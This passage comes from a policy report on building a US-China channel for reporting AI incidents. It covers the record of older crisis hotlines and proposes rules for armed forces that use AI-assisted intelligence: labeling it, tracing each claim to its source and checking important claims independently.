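Triolo also told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on. OpenAI waited about four weeks after finding the Medicare intrusion to tell Australia, and a channel between governments would not by itself have shortened that delay.

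The channel must also carry messages that the other side can trust. Kahl proposes that both countries promise not to use AI to fake or manipulate official communications, and agree on ways to verify text and voices. A forged call from an American general, claiming that a missile launch was a mistake, could be more dangerous than no call at all. Sun wants technical checks that help distinguish a genuine system failure from a hostile act. These checks would probably require a country to reveal something about its failed system, which would raise a smaller version of the secrecy problem in Daley's monitoring agreement.

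Older hotlines have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an intervention.

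The United States and China have had more trouble talking during crises. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A government may refuse to talk because it does not yet know what happened or because it wants to show anger, and a new telephone line solves neither problem.

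Contacts have continued since the September announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Export controls had also dominated the failed talks in Switzerland.

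Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, but its publisher, BigGo Finance, is a news aggregator, and the claim needs confirmation from an official text. It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet.

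In theory, the channel would take little effort to set up and would guard against a real danger. It could help most with events like the Medicare intrusion, in which a company knows that its software caused the incident by accident and the victim does not. It would have helped less with the false report on the Chinese ship, because American officers believed the report and so knew of no accident to announce.

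### Rules inside a command

Armed forces can reduce errors of that second kind without a rival's cooperation. Three rules would address the weaknesses that the ship incident exposed: labeling intelligence that AI helped produce, tracing each claim to its source, and checking important claims without using the same model. The evidence for these rules comes mainly from that incident and from experiments on automation bias, since nobody has published a trial of them in a military headquarters.

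If nearly every report carried a label reading only "AI-assisted", officers would soon learn to ignore it. A label describing what the model did would be more useful, because officers have good reason to recheck a report if the model inferred a ship's cargo from scattered intelligence, but little reason if it only corrected the grammar of a finished report.

Tracing would let an officer follow the claim "this ship carries nuclear components" back to a line in the manifest or an intercepted message. If the trail ended at a chatbot's answer, the officer would know the claim still lacked evidence. Someone would still have to check the original document, because language models can invent sources or misdescribe real ones.

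The Pentagon adopted traceability as one of five principles for AI in 2020. As the Belfer Center describes it, the principle requires staff to have the skills and methods needed to use AI. A commander who wanted every sentence in an intelligence report to have a visible source would therefore need a more specific rule.

The third rule guards against a shared fault that makes several agencies agree on a mistake. Asking a different company's model would help somewhat, but two models may have learned the same error from similar training data. It would be better for a person to examine the original evidence or look for separate evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo.

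Such checks take time. Suppose a command produces 200 AI-assisted reports a day and each takes half an hour to verify. Checking them all would take 100 hours, or a full working day for about 12 analysts. If only ten reports could lead to the use of force, checking those would take five hours. The command would have to choose them by the possible consequences of an error, not by how confident the model's output sounded. It would also need an exception for emergencies, when a delay could be as dangerous as a mistake.

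The error logs Sun proposed in the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange would help a command judge whether its rules were working. Staff would record each case in which a system's output differed sharply from what it should have been, and sort the failures by type and effect. After a year, the command might find that its officers caught most invented facts but few omissions, and train them accordingly. Staff would have a reason to leave things out, though, because the logs would be embarrassing if they leaked.

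Internal rules can reassure an opponent only if the opponent knows about them. Kahl suggests exchanging testing principles and descriptions of procedures, but not code. For example, an American officer could tell a Chinese counterpart that two people must examine the original evidence before a boarding, without revealing which model wrote the report. The Chinese officer could not confirm that the Americans followed the procedure, but might find an explanation of a later mistake a little easier to believe.

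### The case for keeping some ambiguity

Most of these measures assume that a state gains when others understand its armed forces better, but some governments may disagree. In the example of the 40 data centres, mixing military and civilian work wasted nine of the enemy's ten missiles. An enemy might also hold back for fear of killing civilians, as the players in the CSIS wargame did when they considered attacking data hubs.

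Uncertainty about abilities can also be useful. Hickey gives the example of Japan, which has no nuclear weapons programme but gains influence in security talks because it could build the bomb. He suggests that states might use the threat of developing their own AI models in a similar way. He also accepts that some openness would be harmful, for instance if it helped an enemy find the nuclear forces a country needs for retaliation.

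These are good reasons to keep particular secrets, but not to keep everything secret. A government can make an attack harder by hiding the location of a backup data centre and still state clearly that no commercial model takes part in nuclear warning. Without that statement, a rival could mistake an ordinary cloud failure for a threat to the government's nuclear forces and prepare for the reaction it expects.

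Ambiguity also protects sites less reliably in war than in peace. The observer who thought a site was 27% likely to be military would have spared it in peacetime but had a reason to attack it in wartime. If her estimate was right, about 73 of every 100 such sites would be civilian.

An army that shares a data centre may accept this risk because sharing gives its own servers a better chance of surviving. The hospitals and banks in the same building face the same danger, and their cloud provider may never have told them who the other customers are.
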